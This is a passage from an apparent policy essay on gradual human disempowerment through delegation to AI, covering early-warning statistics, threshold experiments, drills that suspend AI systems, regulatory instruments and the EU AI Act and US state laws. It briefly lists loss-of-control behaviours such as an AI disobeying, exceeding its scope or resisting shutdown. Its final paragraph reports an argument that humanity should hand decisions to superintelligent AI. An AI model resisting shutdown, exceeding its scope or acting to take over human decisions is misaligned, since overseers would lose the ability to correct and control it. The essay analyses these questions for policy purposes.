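#### Conditions, false alarms and misses

The method requires that conditions change slowly compared with the system's recovery, that the pull back toward its normal state weaken gradually, and that shocks keep roughly the same size and character. If AI outages become more severe, for example, variance will rise even if institutions recover as fast as ever. Checking autocorrelation as well helps, but autocorrelation also rises if outages last longer.

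Looking only at known collapses creates another kind of false alarm. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings showed in 2012 that systems that collapse purely by chance can show apparent warning signals beforehand, even though their conditions have not changed. Researchers who test warning signals only on past collapses will therefore overestimate how well they work.

Watching for slower recovery can also miss a real danger, because a large shock may push a system over a threshold while it still recovers quickly from small ones. Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfus Johnsen found no slowing down before the abrupt warmings recorded in Greenland's ice, and concluded in 2010 that random fluctuations had probably caused them.

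Even under good conditions, the method needs a lot of data. Suppose autocorrelation rises from 0.5 to 0.7. With 100 measurements before the change and 100 after, the difference is about 1.8 times its standard error, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Collecting those 200 measurements would take almost four years with weekly data and fifty years with quarterly data.

Delegation to AI seems to fit these conditions poorly. A company can release a much better model in a day, while a ministry may need years to rebuild its staff. Weekly appeal backlogs or the time taken to correct wrong benefit payments might provide enough data, but only if people make the corrections. If an AI system corrects its own mistakes, recovery gets faster and the indicator improves, even though the danger is growing because staff are losing the ability to make corrections themselves.

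### Thresholds in ecological data

In 2020 the ecologist Helmut Hillebrand and his co-authors also looked for thresholds directly, combining 36 meta-analyses with more than 4,600 measured effects of global change on natural communities. If detectable thresholds were common, the effects should have become disproportionately larger and more variable above some level of environmental pressure. They rarely found this. Effects mostly grew progressively with the pressure, and they varied widely even when it was weak. They concluded that ecologists should stop expecting data to reveal thresholds useful for managing nature.

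That conclusion supports the continuous framing more as a guide to action than as a description of nature. When the researchers simulated data with built-in thresholds, a little random variation was enough to hide the thresholds, so their method could have missed many real ones.

Other ecologists have found thresholds by studying a single pressure closely. Miguel Berdugo and co-authors reported earlier in 2020 that drylands worldwide change abruptly at three levels of aridity, affecting first plants, then soils, and then plant cover. Rebecca Spake and co-authors stressed in a 2022 review that whether researchers detect a threshold depends partly on the scale they study. An average over many lakes can hide abrupt collapses in individual lakes, just as an average over many people can hide sudden losses of skill by individuals. Hillebrand and co-authors made their case again in 2023, calling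 thresholds a tempting but often unsuitable idea for managing biodiversity change.

Both sides' arguments count against relying on passive observation of delegation to AI. If 4,600 measurements of natural communities can't reliably show whether thresholds exist, a few years of national statistics on AI won't either. Neither a smooth trend nor a sudden jump in one indicator would be strong evidence for or against a threshold. But institutions are easier to check than lakes, because people can deliberately test whether they still work without AI.

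### Suspending the AI system

The strongest test is to suspend an AI system and see whether people can do its work. It is also one of the few ways to detect that society has crossed a threshold without noticing.

Hardly anyone seems to have run such a drill on a public institution that relies on modern AI. The nearest evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI can do, which runs experiments comparing how quickly programmers finish tasks with and without it. In February, METR (2026) reported that its newest data were unreliable, mainly because more programmers were refusing to take part if it meant working without AI. METR had also cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some off. According to Dubach, the study covered 57 programmers, and 30–50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI.

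In the November report, the median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep their coding agents. The question was hypothetical, but the answers give a rough measure of how big a loss a suspension would feel like.

Neither finding shows that people have become unable to work without AI. A person who refuses to wash clothes by hand could still do it if the machine broke. But if nobody is willing to work without AI, researchers lose the comparison group they need to measure its effects, and fewer people stay in practice.

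#### What unplanned suspensions show

Cyberattacks have forced institutions to work without computer systems simpler than AI. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Workers restored it within about six hours by going to the substations and switching the equipment back on by hand. They could do this because the manual switches still worked and people knew how to use them.

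In May 2021, Ireland's health service shut down its computers after a ransomware attack. Hospitals went back to pen and paper, cancelled many appointments, and took about four months to restore all their systems. They kept running, but their normal workload had come to depend on computers in ways that weren't obvious until the shutdown.

#### Why capacity can look intact

Records are a poor guide to whether people could take over from an AI system. An office may have qualified staff, up-to-date manuals and a named reviewer for every decision, even though no reviewer has decided a case alone in years. The reviewers' results will still look good. If the AI is right in 98% of cases, a reviewer who approves everything is also right 98% of the time, while one who studies each case carefully and catches half the errors is right 99% of the time. Their annual performance reports would look almost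 the same, but the first reviewer might be unable to do the job without AI.

The US Naval Academy found a gap of this kind in its own training. It dropped its course in navigating by the stars in 1998, when satellite navigation seemed to have made the skill obsolete, and brought it back in 2015 out of concern that an enemy might disable the satellites. *Who's in Charge?* cites the loss of this skill as one that need not disempower anyone, which is reasonable as long as the satellites work. The Navy was also able to restore the course with help from the Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching it.

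#### How long a drill should last

Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 cases a week and suspend their AI systems. Each office's staff handle 700 cases in the first week. In one office, the staff regain practice and handle 10 more cases each week, so they reach 1,000 after 30 weeks, with a backlog of 4,650. In the other, the staff stay at 700, and after 30 weeks the backlog is 9,000 and still growing.

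Both offices would get the same score on a one-week drill. The drill measures how much staff can do immediately, which is useful for planning for an outage. Learning whether the loss is reversible may take months, because it requires watching whether performance improves. Staff can also get through a short drill by working overtime and postponing the hardest cases, so the results should count errors and postponed cases as well as completed ones.

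Long suspensions are expensive, and in a hospital or an air traffic control centre they could lead to deaths. A safer test is to have staff decide a random sample of cases without seeing the AI system's answers, while the usual process continues. This tests their skill, but it can't show whether the office could handle the full volume, whether other software would fail without the AI system, or whether anyone has the authority to switch it off.

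A failed drill doesn't prove that an office has passed a point of no return, because new staff and training might restore its ability to do the work. But if the office does worse in drills every year and recovers more slowly each time, that is evidence of approaching danger that usage figures alone could not provide. Under the continuous framing, the same results measure how much capacity people have lost.

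A successful drill shows that staff have kept their skill, but it does not give them back any influence if the AI system's decisions remain final. An office may also pass because the rest of the country is still using AI, which lets it borrow staff from its neighbours and send difficult questions to a ministry whose own systems are running. None of that help would be available if every office lost the same AI system on the same day.

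## Policy targets under each framing

A drill can show how quickly a ministry's staff could take work back from AI, but the result has no effect unless a rule attaches a consequence to it. The continuous framing favours rules that make each step of delegation slightly more burdensome, while the threshold framing favours absolute limits on delegation.

Economists have a standard account of when each kind of rule works better. In 1974 Martin Weitzman compared a charge on each unit of pollution with a limit on the number of units, when the regulator doesn't know what it costs firms to cut pollution. The charge tends to do better if every unit does about the same damage, and the limit if damage rises steeply beyond some point.

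Believing in a point of no return is not enough by itself to justify a cap on delegation. A cap makes sense if people know roughly where that point lies. If it could be anywhere, a charge equal to the expected loss from each step works without anyone having to decide where to set a cap, though the charge might need to be high enough to stop almost all new delegation.

### Seven instruments

The first four instruments in the table suit the continuous framing, and the other three suit the threshold framing.

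| Instrument | What officials measure | Who acts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on automation | Spending on AI, or decisions that no person reviews | Tax authority | Firms relabel the work |
| Review that grows with the stakes | Possible harm from a wrong decision, and how well people check it | Organisations that use AI | Reviewers approve everything |
| Practice quota | Share of cases that staff decide without AI | Employer | Staff get only the easy cases |
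| Support for human participation | People and money in a process | Legislature | People keep their jobs but lose their authority |
| Reserved functions | Who makes the final decision | Legislature and courts | A person signs what AI wrote |
| Cap | Share of decisions that AI makes | Regulator | Organisations treat it as an allowance |
| Duty with a trigger | A model's size or abilities, or the harm it does | Usually the developer | The trigger comes too late or never |

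A government could slow delegation to AI by narrowing the gap between taxes on labour and taxes on equipment and software. Kulveit and colleagues point out that employing people involves minimum wages, safety standards, social security contributions and income tax, while AI systems carry few equivalent costs. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at roughly 25–34%, but equipment and software at only about 5% after the 2017 tax reform.

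A tax on automation would also give the treasury a financial interest in automation. If the tax raised enough money to replace income tax, the state would no longer depend on its citizens' wages, which is the outcome Kulveit and colleagues fear. And unless the rate varied with the type of decision, the tax would discourage using the tenant's lease adviser as much as using a system that decides appeals.

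Review requirements can be more selective. Stix and colleagues recommend that organisations first decide whether a setting is high-stakes and then give the AI system only the permissions it needs for its task. A system that summarises benefit claims, for example, doesn't need permission to stop payments. An auditor can check a list of permissions much more easily than they can judge how carefully somebody reviewed a file. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict oversight to lose business to firms that don't, so these requirements would have to bind competitors too.

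Practice quotas have no obvious correct level. In the simulation of mandatory practice, human capability rose gradually with the quota, so the choice depends on how much people are willing to give up for more capability.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* proposes constitutionally protected budgets for long-term planning, which only a supermajority could change, and would reserve some major decisions for human deliberation. It argues that people lose the ability to deliberate if they don't use it. To keep people able to govern, it accepts the inefficiency of leaving them decisions that AI might make better. Reserving decisions looks like a threshold rule, but the paper's argument for it is about gradual decay. The paper doesn't specify which decisions to reserve.

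### The rules in late 2026

The EU's AI Act uses both framings. It sets a threshold by requiring human oversight only for systems in a listed high-risk category. Within that category the duty is a matter of degree, because *Article 14* requires oversight "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". People must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions to this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where the state has the most power over individuals.

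These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them (Cooley, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into products (Council of the EU, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

When the duties do apply, regulators will have to decide what counts as compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to expensive trials of whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that there is a stop button, but it takes a trial to learn whether staff would press it at the right moment. The Act also requires providers to make reviewers aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this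 focus on providers neglects causes in the system's design and the reviewer's working conditions. Reviewers who know about the bias may still approve everything if they have only two minutes per case.

Article 14 is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and it applies to each system separately. A ministry could properly oversee each of fifty systems and still lose the ability to work without them.

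#### American state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, relies on thresholds. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a "single incident". The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

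Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Suppose AI systems wrongly took $1,000 each from two million benefit claimants over five years. The losses would total $2 billion, but there would be no single incident, and each system might have done exactly what its operator asked.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act covers developers with revenue above $500 million and requires them to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

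An annual audit can take place even if nothing has gone wrong, and the same is true of the summaries of risks from internal use that California requires, by default every three months. In principle, these duties could reveal a slow change. But they apply to the developer, whose records won't show whether a county court could still work without the developer's product.

#### Companies' thresholds and red lines

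California's law lets large developers set their own capability thresholds, which are test results that trigger stronger safeguards. Companies' published policies mostly cover abilities such as helping make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or automating AI research. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation in 2025, which is closer to the loss of influence. But a society could hand over most of its decisions to a model that had crossed none of these thresholds.

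Definitions of loss of control have a similar gap. Stix and colleagues quote a bill by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that lists ways operators can lose control of an AI system, such as the system disobeying instructions, exceeding its intended scope or resisting shutdown. The gradual disempowerment argument doesn't depend on any system doing these things.

Calls for red lines are the most direct application of the threshold framing. In September 2025 more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures urged governments to agree on international red lines for AI by the end of 2026. Their examples included AI systems that copy themselves without human control, and giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. From December 2026, the EU's amending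 law also bans AI tools that make nude images of real people without their consent. Legislators can agree on such bans fairly easily because the harm is plain and few respectable organisations want the product, but they would find it harder to ban a system that shortens waiting times for welfare benefits.

| Rule | What sets it off | Would it respond to a slow loss of influence with no incident? |
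|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Use in a listed high-risk area | Partly, one system at a time |
| California's SB 53 | Training compute and revenue, then risks or incidents | Hardly, since its reports cover catastrophic risks |
| New York's RAISE Act | Revenue, then a critical incident | Hardly |
| Illinois's SB 315 | A developer's size, then the calendar | Only if auditors looked for it |
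| Companies' capability thresholds | A model's test results | No |
| Red lines on delegation | Handing over a listed function | Yes, but only for that function |

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act comes closer to what is missing. Since January 2025, it has required banks and insurers to plan how they would leave a technology supplier that supports a critical function, and to test the plan, whether or not an incident has occurred. But a bank can comply by switching to another supplier's AI system. To protect human influence, the plan would have to show that people could do the work.

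### Experiments with known and unknown thresholds

Even if lawmakers could set a limit on delegation to AI, it would help only if firms and governments stayed within it. The best evidence on how people behave near a shared threshold comes from games that economists designed to study climate negotiations.

In *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) had 300 students in Germany play for real money in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten cheap chips, at €0.10 each, and ten expensive ones, at €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each group member, including the contributor. A cheap chip therefore cost its contributor more than it returned, but it earned the group €0.50 in total.

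One set of groups played only this game, in which harm was gradual. In the other two sets, every player also lost €15 unless the group contributed enough chips. One of these sets knew that the threshold was 150. The other knew only that it was equally likely to be any number from 100 to 200, and a computerised wheel picked it at the end. Players first proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

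| | No threshold | Known threshold | Uncertain threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best total for the group | 100 | 150 | 200 |
| Average total contributed | 49 | 151 | 77 |
| Players who gave at least what they pledged | 33% | 98% | 18% |

Eight of the ten groups with a known threshold avoided the loss. With an uncertain threshold, nine of the ten were sure to suffer it, and the tenth had a 7% chance of avoiding it. An earlier paper, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), found that uncertainty about how much players would lose did not have this effect. These results suggest that people may be able to cooperate on delegation without agreeing on how bad disempowerment would be, provided they agree on where it begins.

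#### How narrow the range has to be

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) compares five levels of uncertainty about the tipping point, all centred on 150. Its model predicts how narrow the range must be for cooperation to hold.

Suppose a group has reached the range from 100 to 200. One more expensive chip lowers each player's chance of losing €15 by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15. With the usual €0.05 return, the buyer gains €0.20 for a chip that costs €1. The ten players together gain €2, so the group should want the chip although no individual has a selfish reason to buy it. If the range runs only from 145 to 155, the same chip lowers the risk by ten points and is worth €1.55 to its buyer. A chip pays for itself if

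width of the range ≤ 15 / (1 − 0.05) ≈ 15.8 chips

Behaviour changed about where the model predicted. When the range was 145 to 155, four of ten groups made themselves completely safe and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. When it was 140 to 160, every group failed. The results for the known threshold and the widest range match those in the other paper, evidently because they come from the same sessions, so they don't count as a second confirmation.

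Other researchers have since found similar effects in repeated games. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 240 people play in groups of six over ten rounds. Groups that knew the threshold was $120 had a 90% chance of avoiding the loss on average, compared with 42% for groups told only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups received a warning that narrowed the range. Narrowing it to $84 to $156 did not help, but narrowing it to $108 to $132 significantly raised contributions. Groups given the narrower range had a 61% chance of avoiding the loss, although the sample was too small to rule out luck as the reason for that improvement.

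Knowing where the line is is not always enough, either. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, also by Hurlstone, White and Newell, describes an online game with 750 people. All the groups that knew they had to give up half their money reached the threshold, but only 64% did when they had to give up three-quarters. When the threshold was uncertain but centred on the higher amount, 28% of groups contributed that much.

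#### Do the results support bright lines?

A known threshold worked in these games because crossing it automatically cost everyone money. Barrett had argued earlier that in such a case the natural consequences of crossing the threshold enforce a treaty. A legal cap on delegation carries no such automatic penalty, so somebody has to enforce it. The experiments therefore support limits with a sure and substantial penalty more than limits in general. For uncertain thresholds, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend enforcement, citing the trade restrictions that helped an international treaty protect the ozone layer.

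In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, the rise from 49 chips to 77 came with a change in the danger itself. The groups with an uncertain threshold had an extra €15 per person at stake, and the instructions described the game in neutral terms. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether talk of thresholds motivates people more than talk of increments when the facts stay the same. Barrett and Dannenberg nevertheless conclude that the emphasis on "dangerous" climate change probably increased efforts to cut emissions.

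Delegation also looks more like the games that went badly, because nobody can place its threshold within 10% or even say which values are more likely. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* found that cooperation suffered most when players did not know the odds. It also found that early signs that others would contribute and share the burden fairly helped groups cope. In *You Know, So I Know!* (Stangenberg and Xu, 2025), letting players look for private information about the threshold raised success by 12 percentage points. Letting them see whether others had looked raised it by another 11 points. Governments might build some trust in the same way by publishing the results of their drills, even if the drills couldn't locate the threshold.

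States and firms differ from the student players in ways that make cooperation easier in some respects and harder in others. The students had equal money and equal losses, and nobody could force them to contribute. A government can bind every bank in its territory by law, which removes much of the problem between firms but leaves the one between countries. A handful of companies supply the most capable models, so an agreement might need fewer parties than a climate treaty does. But a firm that limits delegation may lose customers to one that doesn't, and the students faced no such competition. The students also saw the result within the session, while a minister who delegates too much may retire long before the effects appear.

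### A ministry that automates benefit decisions

Suppose a ministry in an EU country decides 100,000 benefit claims a year. AI could decide any of them at almost no cost.

| Type of claim | Claims a year | Staff cost per claim | Total staff cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewals | 60,000 | €20 | €1.2 million |
| First claims | 30,000 | €60 | €1.8 million |
| Contested cases | 10,000 | €300 | €3.0 million |

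Under the AI Act, whether the ministry's AI systems count as high-risk depends largely on how it divides up the work. The European Commission's *Essential Services* guidance treats a system that recommends whether to grant unemployment benefit as high-risk, even if a caseworker makes the decision. Tools that translate applications or summarise medical reports can be exempt, provided they do no more than that and the caseworker reviews the relevant information. A tool that only chooses which office handles a case falls outside the category altogether. The ministry could adopt the translation, summary and routing tools without having any high-risk system, although together they would shape most of what a caseworker sees.

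#### A charge

Suppose the government charges the ministry €40 for each decision that no person reviews. The ministry would keep people on renewals, which cost only €20 each in staff time, and automate the contested cases, where automation saves €300 each. The charge would have the opposite of its intended effect because the decisions that need the most judgement also take the most staff time.

A charge that rises with the stakes avoids this. If the charge is €5 for a renewal, €40 for a first claim and €350 for a contested case, the ministry automates renewals and first claims and leaves contested cases to people. It saves €3 million in staff costs and pays €1.5 million in charges.

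However, a charge sets the price of delegation but does not limit the amount. If a shortage of experienced staff raised the cost of a contested case to €400, the ministry could save money by automating all 10,000 cases at once. The treasury might also increase the ministry's budget to cover the charge, and the charge would then have no effect.

#### A cap

Now suppose there is no charge, but AI may decide no more than half of all claims. To save as much as possible, the ministry would use its 50,000 automated decisions on all the contested cases, all the first claims and 10,000 renewals. It would save €5 million of its €6 million in staff costs, but people would decide only renewals, so a cap on the number of decisions does little to protect the skills that matter.

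The government could instead reserve contested cases for people. That would protect those skills, but the ministry would forgo €3 million in savings. If staff took six weeks over a contested case and AI took a day, 10,000 people would wait longer for money they might need for rent. If staff also got 6% of these cases wrong and AI only 4%, the rule would cause 200 extra wrong decisions a year. Defenders of a reserved function have to argue that keeping people able to decide justifies the lost savings, delays and errors.

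Another weakness of caps is that people treat them as permission. A ministry that automates 30% of its decisions under a 50% cap appears to have 20 points to spare, and its finance department will ask why it doesn't use them. In the EU's emissions trading system, a country that cuts its emissions can leave more allowances for others to use, which economists call the waterbed effect. A national cap shared among ministries would have the same flaw. Governments also tend to loosen caps that start to constrain them. Congress has raised, extended or redefined the US debt limit more than 70 times since 1960.

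#### A combination

The government could combine the charge that grows with the stakes with a minimum amount of human work. Staff would decide a random 20% of each type of claim without seeing the AI system's answer. Random selection would stop managers from giving staff only the easy claims. In an ordinary year, people would decide all the contested cases because of the charge, and a fifth of the rest because of the minimum. This would cost €0.6 million more than the charge alone.

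That extra cost works like an insurance premium. If contested cases became so expensive that the ministry chose to pay the charge, people would still decide 2,000 of them a year, and the ministry would have staff who could train others. At the same error rates as before, those 2,000 cases would include about 40 extra mistakes. The ministry could avoid some of these by having AI check each decision after the caseworker made it and before the letter went out.

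The combination also needs a trigger that can take effect before a scandal. For instance, the ministry might have to stop further automation if a drill showed that its staff could not, within a year, return to deciding every claim themselves. The one-year limit would be a policy benchmark, but the drill would measure the capacity that the rule is meant to protect.

The minimum could become a target too, since a ministry required to leave 20% of claims to people will seldom leave 25%. The charge gives the ministry a reason to exceed the minimum where automation saves little, and repeated drills would show whether 20% was enough.

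## Urgency, deadlines and fatalism

A government that plans to stop automating if its staff fail a drill must still decide how soon to start running drills. People who believe in a point of no return have a deadline for acting, but they may feel free to wait while that point seems far off, and see no use in acting once society seems to have crossed it. People who think every step does harm always have a reason to act, but no particular reason to act today, and they can excuse any single step as small.

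| Inference | Valid if | Mistaken if |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold is far off, so we can wait | People know roughly where it is and can respond before they reach it | The response takes longer than the time left, or nobody knows where the threshold is |
| We have crossed it, so we may as well give up | The crossing is nearly certain and there is nothing left to protect | Society may not have crossed it, or further steps would make things worse |
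| Every step matters equally, so any day will do | Delay costs little and acting stays as easy as it is now | People postpone again and again, or steps become harder to reverse |
| This step is too small to matter | Its benefit is larger than its share of the harm | People compare its harm with the total harm instead of with its own benefit |

### How long a government can wait

On the earlier scale from 0 to 100, suppose a society has reached 40, everyone knows that the threshold is at 64.5, and delegation rises by 3 points a year. The society will cross the threshold in about eight years. If passing a law and retraining staff takes five years, and delegation keeps rising meanwhile, the government has to start within about three. If better AI doubles the pace to 6 points a year, the society will cross in about four years, so even a government that starts now will finish too late.

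Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a similar point about American politics in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). He writes that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI can go from a toy to something that transforms society in that time. Safety advocates have therefore concentrated on measures that make it possible to react quickly later, such as transparency laws and data on AI's effects on jobs. Amodei says these are not enough. They can still give a government more time, as can keeping trained staff. If the government in the example could respond in one year instead of five, then at the original pace it could safely wait about seven years.

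All of this assumes that people know where the threshold is. If it could be anywhere above 40, there is no safe period, and the first year of waiting carries a 5% risk of crossing it. Waiting might still be worthwhile if people learned a lot about where the threshold is in that year, but they would have to actively investigate, for instance by running drills.

### Deciding that it is too late

Suppose there is a probability q that society has already crossed the threshold without noticing. One more point of delegation then costs about

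a + (1 − q) × h × B

where a is the harm that each point does anyway, B is the loss from crossing, and h is the risk that the next point crosses the threshold if society hasn't crossed it yet.

Let a be 1, h be 1/60 and B be 1,000, and suppose one more point of delegation brings 5 units of benefit. If people are sure that the threshold is still ahead, the point brings nearly 18 units of expected harm and they should refuse it. They should accept it once they are more than 76% sure that they have crossed the threshold. If B is 10,000, they need to be about 98% sure, so people should be more certain before they stop trying to prevent a worse catastrophe.

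Even a justified decision to give up on avoiding one threshold applies only to that threshold. A country that had lost control of its economy might still be able to protect its courts. People who expected to lose control altogether could still try to influence how it happened.

Some people give up on avoiding a threshold because they think nobody can stop society from reaching it. But people may be able to prevent together what none of them could prevent alone. Suppose a pause in AI development would work only if four leading companies joined, and each would join if it expected the other three to, but not otherwise. If all four expect the pause to work, they all join and it works, but if they all expect it to fail, none joins and it fails.

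*The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". In the example of the four companies, the belief is false only while enough of them reject it.

### Postponing action that is never urgent

Suppose a ministry could set up an office to review AI decisions with 20 units of effort, and each month without the office does harm equivalent to 1 unit of effort. The minister feels that the effort would be 10% less painful next month. Postponing therefore seems to save 2 units of effort and do only 1 unit of harm, and the minister reaches the same conclusion every month. After five years, the delay has done 60 units of harm, three times the effort of setting up the office.

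A deadline might help, but a distant one can make things worse. In a field experiment published in 2022, Stephen Knowles and co-authors invited people to complete a survey that would earn a donation for charity, and gave them a week, a month or no deadline. The response rate was lowest with a month and highest with no deadline. People who had a month seem to have felt free to put the survey off, while those without a deadline may have assumed that the researchers wanted a prompt reply. A target for 2040 could likewise lead a minister who expects to leave office in 2028 to put off reform, though reforming a ministry is very different from answering a survey.

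Climate campaigners have used deadlines too. In 2018 the IPCC reported that keeping warming to 1.5 °C would require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030. Newspapers and campaigners turned this into a warning that the world had twelve years to prevent a catastrophe. In 2019 Shinichiro Asayama and co-authors called such deadlines dangerous and urged the IPCC to challenge them openly. The 2030 date was a policy benchmark, not a physical threshold. A government could defend a date for introducing drills as a benchmark too, provided it didn't claim that missing the date would immediately lead to disaster.

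### How people respond to warnings

In an experiment that Kopp and colleagues cite in their wider critique, Formanski and co-authors (2022) found little sign that talk of tipping points creates urgency or makes people feel helpless. They randomly assigned 381 people to receive a message about steadily rising temperatures, a message about abrupt changes beyond tipping points, a general warning, or no message. The first two messages came with an animated graph.

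Readers of the tipping-point message rated abrupt changes as more likely than readers of the steady message did, at 5.6 against 4.8 on a seven-point scale. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how serious a risk they considered climate change, how controllable they considered its consequences, or how much they believed they or society could achieve. Both groups donated about €7 more from a possible €50 prize than people who had read nothing. Neither gave significantly more than people who had read the general warning, so the donations don't show that describing the path of warming made a difference.

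Each group had only about 95 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. Most participants were also already worried about the climate. More importantly, the message described thresholds that people could still avoid and gave no date for reaching them. The experiment therefore didn't test how people respond to a deadline or to news that it is too late, when they would be most likely to rush or give up.

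*Public perceptions of climate tipping points* (Bellamy, 2023) surveyed a representative sample of 1,773 British people. A quarter had not heard of any of the ten tipping points it listed. While 28.8% expected humanity's response to climate change in general to be effective, only 20.0% expected this of its response to tipping points. The share who expected an ineffective response rose only from 46.1% to 49.2%, and more than half of the difference came from people who said they didn't know, which suggests uncertainty more than fatalism.

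Despite doubt about humanity's response, a majority of people supported each of the six options in the survey, from 82.8% for energy efficiency to 56.2% for reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. The survey had no comparison group that considered the same options without hearing about tipping points, so we can't tell from it whether that information raised or lowered support.

Bellamy also summarises an earlier study of 287 people at the University of East Anglia, which found a strong narrative of helplessness and collapse. A study of 404 filmgoers found that *The Day After Tomorrow*, a disaster film about a shutdown of the Atlantic circulation, made viewers more concerned about climate change but less inclined to think that abrupt changes were likely. A frightening story can apparently make a danger feel more serious while also making it seem fictional.

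The largest test compared many kinds of climate message. It involved more than 59,000 people in 63 countries, according to Anthropocene's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024). Members of the research team report in Scientific American that messages of doom had no effect on support for climate policies and reduced the effort people put into a task that funded tree planting. Several other messages also reduced that effort, so gloom may not have been the cause.

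#### From climate to AI

In three experiments, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) showed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain headlines about AI catastrophes, its present harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms. This counts against the fear that talk of a distant point of no return distracts people from what AI is doing now. But the experiments did not compare warnings of a gradual loss of influence with warnings of a sudden one, and greater worry may not lead people to act.

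The climate results therefore suggest only that changing a few sentences about whether delegation has a point of no return probably won't change most people's attitudes much. Such changes could have a larger effect for AI, because many people have had settled views on climate change for years but know much less about disempowerment.

The studies also tested members of the public, who have little say in how fast AI develops. Fatalism among a few hundred engineers and executives could matter much more, and no survey of the British public can measure it. A good experiment would randomly assign officials or AI developers to be told that a loss of control is gradual, approaching a threshold, or already unavoidable, then ask them to divide a real budget between prevention, preparation and other goals.

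### False alarms

Weather warnings provide some of the best evidence on whether false alarms damage forecasters' credibility, as Kopp fears could happen at 1.5 °C. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of recent warnings had been false alarms. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) had people use computer advice to decide whether to salt roads against ice. People followed the advice less when it gave more false alarms, but slightly reducing false alarms made little difference. Stating the probability of frost improved their decisions more.

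Probabilities also make it easier to judge a forecaster fairly. A forecaster who says disaster is certain within five years is wrong if none occurs, but one who gives it a 10% chance each year should expect five years without one about 59% of the time. For delegation to AI, though, any such probability would be mostly a guess.

Everyone can see whether a tornado warning was right, but if society can cross a threshold into disempowerment unnoticed, a correct warning may look like a false alarm. A warning can also look like a false alarm because it led people to prevent the harm. Programmers spent years repairing software before the year 2000, and many people concluded from the lack of disasters that the danger had been a myth.

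In a Harvard lecture, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, imagined going back five or ten years and describing today's AI systems to someone who believed that AI would inevitably take over from people. He said that person would probably have predicted much more joblessness and disempowerment than there has been (*OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, The Harvard Crimson, 2026).

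Ball's comparison is imaginary, and he cited no actual predictions. If he is right, it is evidence that institutions replace people more slowly than AI improves, which should make forecasters lengthen their timelines. It is weaker evidence on whether a point of no return exists. Ball conceded that he could be wrong, and that much of liberalism might have to be abandoned if autonomous AI companies began to outcompete human ones.

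Vague warnings avoid false alarms, but they don't prompt action. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, Newsweek, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that in "five or 10 or 20 years" nobody will understand finance, politics or science. No single event would prove this wrong or prompt anyone to act. Kopp and colleagues argue that governments usually change policy after a visible crisis, and that tipping points are too abstract to provide one. Kopp told Grist that nobody will announce that today is the day the West Antarctic ice sheet is collapsing. By contrast, New York City spent heavily on protection after Hurricane Sandy flooded it in 2012. A failed drill could serve as a small crisis of this kind, prompting a ministry to change policy before a real one.

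### The dispute of November 2026

In late November, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether people should deliberately hand decisions to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Citing unnamed sources, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should hand over some of these decisions. Supporters argue that refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical once AI is demonstrably better than people at curing diseases or preventing disasters.

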